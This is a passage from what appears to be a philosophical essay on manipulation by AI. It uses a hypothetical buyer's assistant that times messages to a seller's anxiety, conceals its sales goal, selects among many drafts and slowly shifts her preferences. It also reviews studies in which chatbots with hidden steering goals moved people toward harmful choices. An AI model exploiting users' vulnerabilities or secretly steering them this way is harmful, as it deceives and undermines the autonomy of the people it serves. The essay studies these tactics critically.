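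Messaging Mara on an anxious evening is trickery if the assistant is relying on her being more frightened than the repairs warrant. But if she ignores bills when she is cheerful, she may judge them most accurately when she is anxious, and then the same message wouldn't trick her. The verdict depends on who decides how worried she ought to be. Noggle's original account uses the manipulator's own standards, just as lying depends on what the liar believes. An assistant that only compares sale probabilities has no standard for how worried Mara should be, so on this account it never tricks anyone. Werner (2024) argues more generally that accounts of this kind must consider whether the influencer's beliefs about the target's ideal state are valid.

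In Cohen's counterexample, a shrewd beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop. The father often gives to charity but wouldn't have stopped in the street. In the shop, he has his hand in his pocket and his children are watching, so he gives. The beggar has planned every detail, yet the father acts on his own values and none of his beliefs or feelings is faulty.

In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a different kind of case, in which a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it without being convinced. The case suggests a scale of pressure, with persuasion at the bottom, manipulation in the middle and coercion at the top. The rising probabilities in Mara's table seem to suggest the same scale.

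Cohen doubts that any such scale exists. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who likes toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. You may find the million much harder to resist, but only the threat is coercive. A predictor that accurately measured how well each proposal works could therefore still rank the offer as more coercive than the threat.

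On the pressure account, the anxious evening isn't manipulation, because the assistant doesn't make refusing any worse for Mara. Most people who write about pressure would accept this, since they regard pressure as only one form of manipulation. In 1978 Joel Rudinow combined trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers Mara's case, but it doesn't explain why the two forms belong together.

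### Mistakes, carelessness and interference

Noggle's 2025 book proposes that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives someone a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure gets her to act against her better judgement, as when a parent gives in to nagging just to stop it. On this account, the assistant manipulates Mara if it gets her to sell because of exaggerated fear, or to sign while she still thinks she shouldn't.

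Some pressure seems manipulative even though nobody makes a mistake. In one of Cohen's examples, two parents are discussing a camping trip that one of them doesn't want. The other calls out to ask the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. The reluctant parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them.

Another of Cohen's examples is closer to Mara's evening. You can't make up your mind, though everyone knows you will eventually choose the option that is best for you. A friend worries that you will miss your chance and makes you so anxious that you finally choose that option. Cohen says your friend has manipulated you without leading you into a mistake. Noggle could reply that the anxiety was itself faulty, but he would then have to say how anxious a looming deadline should make you.

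In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk instead treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which someone doesn't choose his method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. Klenk imagines a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment. The voters reason well and reach a sensible conclusion, so she hasn't tricked them, but Klenk still thinks she manipulates them. Her influence isn't hidden in the way a subliminal message is, which fits the title of Klenk (2021), *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless*.

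On Klenk's account, the strictest of these, the assistant manipulates Mara even when it sends the report on an ordinary afternoon, because it chose the report to raise the chance of a sale and would have sent something uninformative if that had worked better. This may explain why the second row of her table looks less innocent once we know how the assistant chose the report. But we don't give someone a friendly pat on the shoulder to reveal reasons either, and nobody would call that manipulation.

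Massimo Renzo's account requires more than carelessness. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. The manipulator uses her thinking for his own ends rather than bypassing it. This is a good description of the assistant that adapted its messages. In 50 of the 55 versions where Mara's reasons favoured keeping the flat, she thought about the decision and was led by that thinking to sell.

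It is unclear which reasons Renzo's account should use, since what is good for Mara, what seems good to her and what she morally ought to do can all differ. Cohen's "salami" case raises another problem. Gabby is indifferent between A and D, but Daphne badly wants her to choose D. Daphne uses good arguments to persuade her to choose B, later to move to C, and finally to D. Gabby responds well to reasons at every step and is content with D, but she has unknowingly been carrying out Daphne's plan.

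### Operating a person as a mechanism

Cohen concludes from such cases that we can't apply any of these definitions without already having some grasp of manipulation. He illustrates this with David, who hopes to see Dina's friend at a party. Dina asks him whether she should go, and he truthfully says she would meet useful people there. Cohen sees no manipulation, although David is thinking about the friend. But if David had approached Dina with the same advice, knowing she was interested in him, Cohen would call it manipulation. It matters who started the conversation, and we couldn't learn that from a formal definition. Similarly, the assistant's report would look more innocent if Mara had asked for it.

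Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept. Cohen's chapter on the anatomy of manipulation lists ten criteria, none of which is necessary. The more of them an influence meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. The table gives rough verdicts on each criterion for the same report at two different times. In both cases, the assistant sends the report only because its model predicts that this will help.

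| Cohen's criterion | Report sent at noon | Report sent on the anxious evening |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of intention | Getting a sale by whatever works | The same |
| Intensity of intention | High | High |
| Getting into the target's head | Yes | Yes |
| Exploiting psychological vulnerability | No | Yes |
| Bypassing or subverting rational control | No | Probably |
| Lack of transparency | She doesn't know about the model | She also doesn't know why it came then |
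| Effect on the target | Better informed | Informed but frightened |
| For the influencer's sake | Yes | Yes |
| Making the target a pawn in a grand plan | If the buyer wants the whole block | The same |
| Influence nobody would expect in the situation | No | Yes |

The metaphor of "mechanification", or operating someone like a machine, unites the cluster. *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (Cohen, 2025) argues that ordinary influence mixes reasons with tone, timing and charm so thoroughly that we can't separate the rational part from the rest. As the listed features become stronger, the metaphor begins to fit, and we start to see the influence as manipulation.

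The metaphor explains why some lies don't seem manipulative. A grumpy man who knows the way to the market says "No clue!" to a stranger because he doesn't want to talk. He deceives the stranger but takes no interest in how the stranger's mind works, and would have told anyone the same thing. The assistant could never lie this way, because it chooses even its lies to suit the listener. Manipulation can also be truthful. Cohen's *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* answers no to both questions, and cites research in which people were as willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier when he said "because I have to make some copies" as when he said he was in a rush.

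### When the machine is not a metaphor

A predictor with an accurate mechanistic model of everybody creates a problem for Cohen's view. The metaphor of operating a person as a mechanism separates manipulation from other influence only if some influence doesn't bring it to mind. If the assistant calculates the effect of everything it tells Mara, "it operates her as a mechanism" is true of all of it, so the description doesn't show which parts are manipulative. Byrnes reached a similar conclusion about the idea of manipulation itself.

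Cohen could reply that people, not the predictor, do the perceiving, and that they will keep seeing a difference between the noon report and the evening one. They may, but their perceptions could change. People who know how the assistant works might see manipulation in everything it writes, or they might get used to it. The second possibility is worse under Cohen's last criterion, because a well-timed message stops being unexpected once every company sends one. The predicted baseline for coercion had the same weakness in the case of the slave owner.

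A better reply separates modelling someone as a mechanism from treating her as one. Suppose Mara's sister knows that Mara panics about money late at night, so she brings up the repairs at breakfast. She has a causal model of Mara too, and she also uses it to choose the hour. If the assistant gave her its exact probabilities, she could choose the hour even better. The two differ in what they use the model for:

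- The assistant chooses the message *m* that maximises P(Mara sells | do(*m*)).
- The sister chooses the message *m* that maximises P(Mara does what her own reasons favour | do(*m*)).

Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". The sister's reasons are also causal levers, because she knows they will influence Mara. But she also chooses them because they are relevant to the decision, and having a better model of Mara gives her no reason to stop choosing them that way.

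The sister's formula still isn't enough. If Mara's reasons favour selling and frightening her is the surest way to make her sell, the formula implies that her sister should frighten her. Renzo thinks that manipulating people towards their own goals still imposes an end on them, because it doesn't leave them free to decide whether and how to pursue those goals. To treat Mara as someone who reasons, her sister also has to care how Mara reaches the decision. She must be willing to learn from Mara that she was wrong about what Mara's reasons favour, which she can't do if she fixes the list of reasons in advance.

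Cohen doesn't think manipulating people is always objectionable. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), he denies that treating people as if they were machines is the same as objectifying them, and points out that politeness and play often involve such treatment. *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* adds that manipulation works as a "social lubricant" where reasoning would fail or make things worse. Cohen seems right about someone who tactfully calms a nervous guest. But most people can do that for each other, and everyone roughly knows the methods. Mara has no model of the assistant and can't pick the hour when it is weakest, so these examples do little to excuse the assistant's influence on her.

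### Manipulators without intentions

Several of these accounts assume that the manipulator intends something, which the assistant might not. Suppose a simpler system sends reports at random times, counts the sales and keeps whichever time produces the most for each owner. For Mara, it settles on Tuesdays after nine. It would be exploiting her anxiety even though it has no information about her moods and doesn't represent anxiety.

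Commercial systems already work in a similar way. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation*, describes a social media platform whose AI learns which videos each user is likely to click on and builds a personal feed to keep people engaged. The encyclopedia sets out the main options for classifying systems like this:

- Manipulation doesn't require any intention, so the system manipulates.
- Manipulation requires an intention, so it doesn't.
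- It manipulates only in a looser sense, or its influence is merely "manipulation-like".
- It manipulates because it operates without concern for how its influence works, as Klenk's account implies.
- It manipulates because its designers didn't take enough care to prevent this.

People can apparently manipulate others without consciously intending to. In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She is trying to make them feel guilty, but doesn't realise it. Joan has a mind, though, so her case shows only that the intention needn't be conscious.

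*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* focuses on what makes someone's behaviour manipulated rather than what makes an influencer manipulative. It argues that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, and that an injustice can occur without anyone intending it. Mara's sale could then be manipulated even if nobody manipulated her, much as a person can be poisoned by a leaking pipe.

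The simple system has something like an aim, because it would have chosen another hour if that hour had led to more sales. But it has nothing like the aim of making Mara reason badly, since it would have left her calm if calm owners sold more often. It is therefore hard to condemn the system on Renzo's account, but easy on Klenk's. Still, "careless" normally describes someone who could have taken care, which a program that counts sales never could, so the blame for carelessness belongs to the people who told it to count only sales.

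### Doing without a definition

Some philosophers think we can answer the moral questions without settling what manipulation is. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation, but only when it violates some other right. That right is hard to find in some cases. The assistant didn't lie to Mara or threaten her. It may have violated her privacy by working out when she is anxious, but if she had told the buyer herself, the timing would seem no better. One could propose a right not to have others exploit one's distress, but this seems to be just a right not to be manipulated.

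Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that made someone complain and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. In Mara's case, we would ask whether a buyer may time his messages for when a seller is least able to think. That question seems easier to answer than whether the timing counts as manipulation. Sunstein wants a legal right against manipulation, and thinks an approximate definition would be enough if it picked out the forms that governments should regulate. His working definition of manipulation is influence that doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Cohen notes that what counts as sufficient depends on prevailing norms.

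These approaches work well when a judge can examine one case at a time, but they are less useful for writing a rule for an AI system before it has interacted with a particular person such as Mara.

The debate is still open. Noggle and Cohen set out their views in the same 2026 journal issue, and De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announce replies by four other writers for March 2027. The last column of the table below assumes a predictor whose probabilities are all correct. With such a predictor, the effects of a message can't be called unforeseen, but the message can still be hidden or open, and Mara's fear can still be exaggerated or reasonable.

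| Account | Influencer's aims | Method | Effect on the target | What a perfect predictor leaves intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | – | The target can't easily notice it | – | All of it, though the predictor may find open messages that work as well |
| Trickery | To cause a state the influencer thinks faulty | – | For Barnhill, a faulty state, typically against her interest | The effect, but the aim only if the predictor has standards for people's mental states |
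| Pressure | – | Adds a cost to refusing, short of coercion | – | All of it, if we measure the cost and not the chance that she gives in |
| Mistake (Noggle 2025) | – | Works by inducing a mistake | A faulty state or a choice against her better judgement | All of it |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | Doesn't choose the method to reveal reasons | – | – | All of it, but a predictor that looks only at sales always manipulates |
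| Interference (Renzo) | To make her respond badly to her reasons | Uses her own reasoning | She does the wrong thing, or the right thing for a wrong reason | Method and effect, but the aim only if the predictor can have one |
| Cluster (Cohen) | Kind and intensity of intention, and for whose sake | Vulnerability, transparency and others | One criterion among ten | Most criteria, but "getting into the target's head" applies every time |

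## Persuasion that cannot be resisted

If Mara could easily have put the repair report aside and answered in the morning, her decision to sell still looks like her own, even if the assistant chose the evening slyly. Several philosophers judge an influence by whether it is resistible, meaning that the person could have declined to follow it without great effort. This test explains a good deal about Mara's case, but it works less well for very good arguments, and even less well for an agent that can choose among thousands of messages.

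### Resistibility as a test

Faden and Beauchamp's scale, which runs from persuasion through manipulation to coercion, ranks influences by how far they control the person. Coercion controls her completely, because she can't resist the threat, and persuasion doesn't control her at all. Some manipulation is mild enough to leave consent valid. An influence's place on the scale depends on what the person can resist, so a threat may control a timid man even if his neighbour could easily resist it.

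How often people give in doesn't show whether they could have resisted. If a shop hands out free chocolate, 99% of passers-by may take some, even though each could easily have walked on. Frankfurt's account of coercion depends on the same distinction, because it says a threat coerces only if the victim could not have kept herself from giving in. So the 70% in Mara's table doesn't show whether she could have resisted the report on the evening she was anxious.

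Yashar Saghai made the idea more precise in 2013, while trying to define which nudges respect freedom of choice. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level makes people more likely to take fruit. On Saghai's account, a customer can easily resist this if she can notice the pull towards the fruit and stop herself from following it, and if nothing in her situation seriously weakens either ability.

Saghai's conditions distinguish two rows of Mara's table that the theories of coercion could not. Mara can read the report on an ordinary afternoon, notice that it makes her want to sell, and wait. She may notice the same desire on the anxious evening, but her anxiety weakens her ability to hold back, which is why the assistant chose that evening.

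### Arguments nobody can resist

Suppose Mara has added up the repair bills wrongly, and her sister shows her that £4,200 and £3,900 make £8,100, not £7,100. Once Mara sees this, she can't go on believing the old total. Her sister's influence is as irresistible as any could be, but it hasn't made Mara less free, because being unable to resist a clear proof is part of thinking well.

Faden and Beauchamp avoid this problem by counting persuasion as noncontrolling however strong it is. That seems right, but it means resistibility no longer separates persuasion from manipulation, so we need another way to identify persuasion before we can apply their ranking.

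One could reply that the test should apply only to actions, since nobody chooses her beliefs. Mara can't help believing that the bills come to £8,100, but she can still refuse to sell. This reply works for a single fact, but it works less well if an assistant can determine everything she believes about the flat, the market and her own future, because she will then act sensibly on beliefs that somebody else has picked.

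### Comparing true claims with false ones

A better reply is to consider what would have happened if the claim had been false. Mara's sister could never, or only very rarely, have walked her through the sum to a wrong answer, whereas a persuader with an irresistible technique that works for any conclusion could have convinced her of either total.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers, based on the assumption that half of the claims people hear are true. It also includes a vague rumour for comparison.

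| Source of the claim | Accepted when true | Accepted when false | Chance that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear proof | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| All-purpose persuader | 99% | 98% | 50.3% |
| Vague rumour | 30% | 29% | 50.8% |

The proof and the all-purpose persuader are equally hard to resist when the claim is true. But people who accept a proof almost always end up with a true belief, while people who listen to the persuader do barely better than chance. The rumour is as uninformative as the persuader but easy to resist, so how hard an influence is to resist is separate from how reliably it leads people to the truth.

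The comparison resembles Fischer and Ravizza's test of reasons-responsiveness, which changes the facts while keeping the process fixed. Here, though, the persuader may adapt to the changed facts, as a predictor would.

It also works for decisions, which are neither true nor false. In the earlier example with 100 versions of Mara's situation, the report that every owner received led her to sell in 93% of the versions where her reasons favoured selling and 5% of those where they favoured keeping the flat. The adapted messages led her to sell in 100% and 91% of these versions, respectively.

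The test has to use the persuader on false claims as well as true ones. An honest person might own an all-purpose persuader and use it only for true claims. Everything Mara accepted from him would then be true, and his persuader would look as good as a proof, but only because he had chosen the claims. She would have no protection if he started using it for false ones. The false claims in the test must also be about as plausible as the true ones, since almost any method looks reliable if the only falsehoods in the trial are absurd.

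Mara can't apply this test to herself while she is reading, because a proof and a perfect sales pitch may feel the same to her. If she knows beforehand that the assistant could have convinced her of anything, being convinced is almost no evidence that a claim is true. Her best defence is to refuse to read its messages or to have someone else check them, though she also misses good arguments that way. So if she knew what kind of sender a message came from, she may have been able to avoid it, even if she couldn't resist it once she opened it.

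### Choosing from a thousand messages

People differ in what persuasion they can resist, but rules usually have to be written for people in general. Under European consumer law, for example, the test is mostly how a practice would affect an average consumer. An agent that selects its messages for each person can evade such a test.

Suppose the assistant drafts 1,000 messages, and each has an independent 1% chance of being one Mara would not resist. If a regulator tested any of them on 100 ordinary owners, about 99 would resist it, so every message would pass. But the chance that Mara would resist all 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, so there is almost certainly at least one she would not resist, and on average there are ten.

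This result depends heavily on the messages being independent. If the 1,000 messages are really 20 ideas, each reworded 50 times, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one message works falls to 18%. People may also differ in how persuadable they are in general. The average of 1% could come from one owner in ten who gives in to 10% of messages and nine who never give in to any. The assistant would then almost certainly have a message that works on the first kind of owner and none that works on the rest, so a randomly chosen owner would have about a 10% chance of being vulnerable.

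Both kinds of dependence are likely, so 99.996% is too high, but the assistant can write more than 1,000 drafts. It would need 459 genuinely different approaches to reach 99%, if Mara is the sort of person who gives in to some of them.

The assistant also has to find the message. Say its model flags 90% of the messages that would work on Mara and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Of the 1,000 drafts, it will flag about nine that work and about 50 that don't, so a flagged message has about a 15% chance of working. That is about fifteen times the chance for a draft picked at random, but still far from certain. If she keeps replying and the failures don't make her warier, the chance that at least one of ten flagged messages works is about 81%.

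A regulator would do better to test the whole procedure, including the selection of messages, and count how many owners sell, because testing the messages one at a time will never reveal the problem.

How well selection works in practice depends on whether different people need different messages, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and others had language models argue with people in Britain about 707 political issues. Personalising the arguments mattered less than using a larger model, training it further to persuade, or telling it to argue with information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and others in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were clearly more persuasive than untailored ones. Neither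 result settles what an assistant could do with a record of how Mara had responded to its earlier messages.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

The 2025 study measured how much a single conversation changes people's views. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) puts the average change at around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, 41% to 52% more than a written message achieved. (The preprint reports 76,977 participants and 17 models, whereas Simon reports just over 42,000 people and 19 models.) Factors that led a model to include more information in its replies also tended to make it more persuasive. The most persuasive models and prompts tended to give the least accurate information, and training that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

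Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

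The researchers tried hard to help the humans. The best persuaders in most groups could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. Many later returned for two coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with the control group (points out of 100) |
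|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Among participants who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well. But the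 experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributes.

The AI persuades largely by stating facts, or what look like facts, so its success looks less like hypnosis than one might fear. But participants were bad at telling the two apart. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think the AI had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues did not assign true and false claims at random, so this isn't quite the comparison between the proof and the all-purpose persuader, but it does suggest that the AI's arguments are closer to the persuader's than we would like. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite work by Thomas Costello and others, who found in 2024 that chatbots could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and in 2026 that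 they could convince people of them.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts.

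When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

The participants and the human persuaders were also strangers typing to each other in a paid study. A persuader whom the participants already knew might have done better than the AI. So might a human who could talk to them face to face, or one who could paste in prepared text, which the platform blocked. The first version of the paper, which appeared in June, called AI "a more capable conversational persuader" than the best humans the team could recruit, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The current version limits the claim to text in both its title and its conclusion.

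### Chatbots with a hidden goal

In those experiments the AI argued openly for a position, but the buyer's assistant has a goal it doesn't tell Mara about. Two other studies are closer to her situation.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to imagine being a user with a problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Participants rated four options, one good and three harmful, before and after talking for at least ten turns with one of three versions of GPT-4o. A neutral version tried to help. A manipulative version had a hidden instruction to steer the participant towards a particular harmful option, and a third version had the same instruction plus a list of established psychological tactics. All three had the participant's personality scores.

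People moved to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial cases and 42% of the emotional ones with the manipulative versions. With the neutral version, they did so in 13% of emotional cases. For financial cases, the figure is 36% in the paper's abstract but 28% in its results. The list of tactics made no clear difference to these shifts. Most participants found the manipulative versions helpful, although some volunteered that they had noticed signs of an ulterior motive.

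The study is small, and the participants had no money or friendship at stake. Three of the four options were harmful, so someone who was merely confused by the conversation would probably have chosen one. Still, Sabour and colleagues provide good evidence that a persuader with a hidden goal can cause much of the harm without any special technique.

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this on a much larger scale, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed an investment, a public policy or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to move them towards one side. The researchers gave one version of the model this hidden goal and told it not to deceive. They gave the other version the same goal and told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

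The clearest measure is the share of people who started on the other side and changed. These percentages come from the paper's raw counts:

| Subject | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Food supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI had a large advantage over the cards for investments, but for supplements only the version told to manipulate beat them. People's actions changed less than their opinions. In the policy conversations, about 15% of participants who had talked to either version gave up part of their bonus for the cause they now favoured, compared with 12% of those who had read cards. That difference could be due to chance.

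The AI's persuasiveness did not clearly depend on manipulative tactics. It used them in 30% of its policy replies when instructed to and 9% when not, yet the two versions changed about as many minds on policy. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less successful, while those that disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media tended to be more successful. These correlations may not be causal, since an AI may appeal to guilt when a conversation is already going badly. But they fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI persuades mostly through the information it provides.

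The results also differed a good deal between countries, especially between India and the other two. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious. The cards for supplements looked like customer reviews and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the AI did so poorly with supplements.

### Outside the laboratory

Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that AI-generated content can match human writing in experiments on influence. The later results go further, but they too come from experiments in which researchers paid people to sit through the conversation.

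Simon accepts the experimental results but doubts that they will translate into much influence outside experiments. He argues that persuading someone is easier than getting her attention or changing a view she already holds firmly. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and others that an AI campaign would spend between $48 and $75 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is real but modest for a technology that produces text at almost no cost, presumably because campaigns still have to pay to reach people. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about their own work, in which the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, longer than most voters would give a campaign's chatbot.

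This is a good reason to doubt predictions that voters will be quickly brainwashed. It is much less comforting for Mara, who hasn't made up her mind and will read whatever the buyer's assistant sends because she is negotiating over her home. Patients asking about treatment and customers choosing a pension are in a similar position. Neither of Simon's obstacles protects somebody who is undecided and has come to the chatbot for help.

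### How far this is from irresistible

None of these experiments found a success rate near the all-purpose persuader's 99%. After talking to an AI, just under half of the people who had opposed a policy supported it. In Akbulut and colleagues' most successful condition, 65% of those who had started on the other side changed, but the cards alone would have changed about as many. The chatbots that Salvi and colleagues told to sell sponsored books succeeded 61% of the time.

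When 65% of a group change their minds, the percentage doesn't show whether they could have resisted. Perhaps each of them could have with a little effort, or perhaps some had no real chance. Most had no reason to try, since they lost nothing by agreeing with a chatbot about high-speed rail. A direct test of resistibility would tell participants beforehand which choice the AI would steer them towards and pay them to keep their original choice. If most of them did, the influence would be resistible in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, even if it works on nearly everyone who isn't on guard. If many still gave in despite a £50 reward for resisting, that would be much more worrying than anything measured so far.

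The experiments also provide little evidence about selection. The chatbots adapted to their partners during the conversation, but none tested 1,000 messages on an accurate model of the person and sent the best one. Today's digital twins are probably too crude for that. The measured effects come from AI systems without such a model, so they don't set an upper limit on how much an assistant with one could influence Mara.

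## Gradual change of preferences over long interaction

Most persuasion experiments measure how one conversation changes an opinion. An assistant that talks to Mara every day for a year could also change what she wants from a home. She might then sell because selling suits her new preferences, even though nobody has lied to her, threatened her or approached her on an anxious evening. Philosophers have argued about a similar problem since the 1980s, but in their examples a lack of options usually changes the person's preferences, and no other agent has to be involved.

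### The fox and the grapes

*Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) introduced the term adaptive preference for a preference formed in response to the options available. The title refers to the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and no longer wants them. Elster used the idea to criticize utilitarianism, which judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him, even though he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he would never get them.

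The buyer who secretly turned down Mara's heating could use the same reasoning. If she decides after a cold winter that she never really liked old buildings, he can truthfully say that she wants to leave.

Elster didn't object to every adjustment. A dancer with a ruined knee may deliberately cultivate a love of teaching, which he would call character planning and regard as good for her autonomy. Both she and the fox end up wanting what they can have, so he needs to explain the difference. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three explanations in Elster's work and thinks none of them is enough:

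- The fox's change of mind is purely causal, while the dancer brings hers about. But her planning has causes too.
- The fox doesn't notice what is happening to him. But people don't usually notice how they come to want dinner or sleep either, and those wants are perfectly healthy.
- Drives shape the fox's preferences, while the dancer's are shaped by her views about what she should want. But those views can be adaptive themselves. In an example from Marilyn Friedman, a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and also wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. If she succeeds, this explanation counts it as character planning, even if she values obedience only because her society offers independent women so little.

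Bovens argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. The fox in the fable presumably still likes ripe grapes in general, which fits badly with his contempt for the ones he can't reach.

### Three diagnoses

Colburn's own answer is that the fox's preference has a covert explanation, one that would stop being the explanation if the fox knew about it. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that he believes it only because they are out of reach. Colburn compares him with cinema-goers who want ice cream because the cinema flashed single-frame adverts during the film. If they still want it after learning about the adverts, they must either have found another reason to want it or experience the desire as an unwelcome craving. Colburn thinks autonomy requires people to decide for themselves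 what is valuable, and that they don't do so when the real explanation for a preference has to stay hidden from them.

This is stricter than asking whether Mara happens to know why her preferences changed. Suppose her assistant remarks that she hardly ever sees her neighbours, and she comes to care less about them. She can say why, and that explanation still holds once she knows it. But a second explanation is that the buyer wanted her flat, so the assistant mentioned her neighbours but never her sister's visits. That explanation might not hold if she knew it, so Colburn's test can give different answers depending on which explanation we use.

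Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences. According to Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Bruckner considers such a preference rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, however she acquired it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, and stopping her from playing would harm her. In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), Bruckner denies that Colburn has shown anything to be wrong with covertly formed preferences, and distinguishes what first caused a preference from what now sustains it. He adds that he would now say more explicitly that a person must reflect on how the preference arose as well as on its content.

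The third diagnosis is about how well the person's life goes. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and proposes a list of central capabilities that everyone should have. One of her examples is Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who seems to have regarded the abuse as painful and bad but simply part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum does not object to adults giving up a childhood wish to fly, since nobody needs to fly to live well. In a 2011 book, Serene Khader narrowed the idea to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, were formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones.

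Breakey replies that Vasanti hasn't adapted her preferences, because she still hates the abuse. He calls this resignation, and thinks critics often confuse it with Hellenistic adaptation, in which someone drops a desire because she will be happier without it. The fox goes further and adopts a false belief about the grapes. Breakey applies the same distinction to a woman in an illiberal society who decides that she doesn't want a career. Her choice may be reasonable and her own, but she reasons as badly as the fox if she concludes that careers are wrong for her daughters too. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* also places the fault in the reasoning, and argues that people sometimes change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference.

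The flourishing diagnosis best explains why Vasanti's acceptance doesn't justify leaving her where she is. It doesn't help much with Mara, who could live well in either home. It also gives no reason to object to an assistant that steers people by any available means towards lives that are good for them.

### A hundred small steps

Suppose the buyer's assistant, which already runs Mara's building, also chats with her every day. She scores four things from 0 to 100 by how much they matter to her in a home. Each conversation moves one score by one point, and these invented numbers show the result of 100 conversations:

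| What matters to Mara | At the start | After 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Living near her sister | 90 | 60 |
| Knowing her neighbours | 70 | 50 |
| Money in the bank | 50 | 75 |
| A home that needs no upkeep | 30 | 55 |

Keeping the flat gives her the first two, and selling it gives her the last two. At the start, keeping scores 160 and selling 80. At the end, selling scores 130 and keeping 110. Each conversation shifts the difference one point towards selling, so Mara first prefers to sell after the 81st, although nothing unusual happens in it. The assistant never tells her anything false. It mentions that her sister is often away, or that a former neighbour enjoys travelling now that she has no roof to mend. Mara thinks about each remark and accepts it. She would have been appalled if she had seen the right-hand column on the first day.

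Mara's approval of each step doesn't protect her. Suppose she would object to any conversation that moved a score by more than five points, but no conversation moves one that far. Her objections limit how fast her priorities can change, but not how far or in which direction, and an assistant with a good model of her can stay just below the limit. This is worse than the case in which Daphne led Gabby from one option to another by good arguments, because the standard Mara uses to judge each step also changes. A rule that required approval at every step would also block some changes that people want. For example, someone giving up alcohol may hate many of the days but be very glad after a year that they did it.

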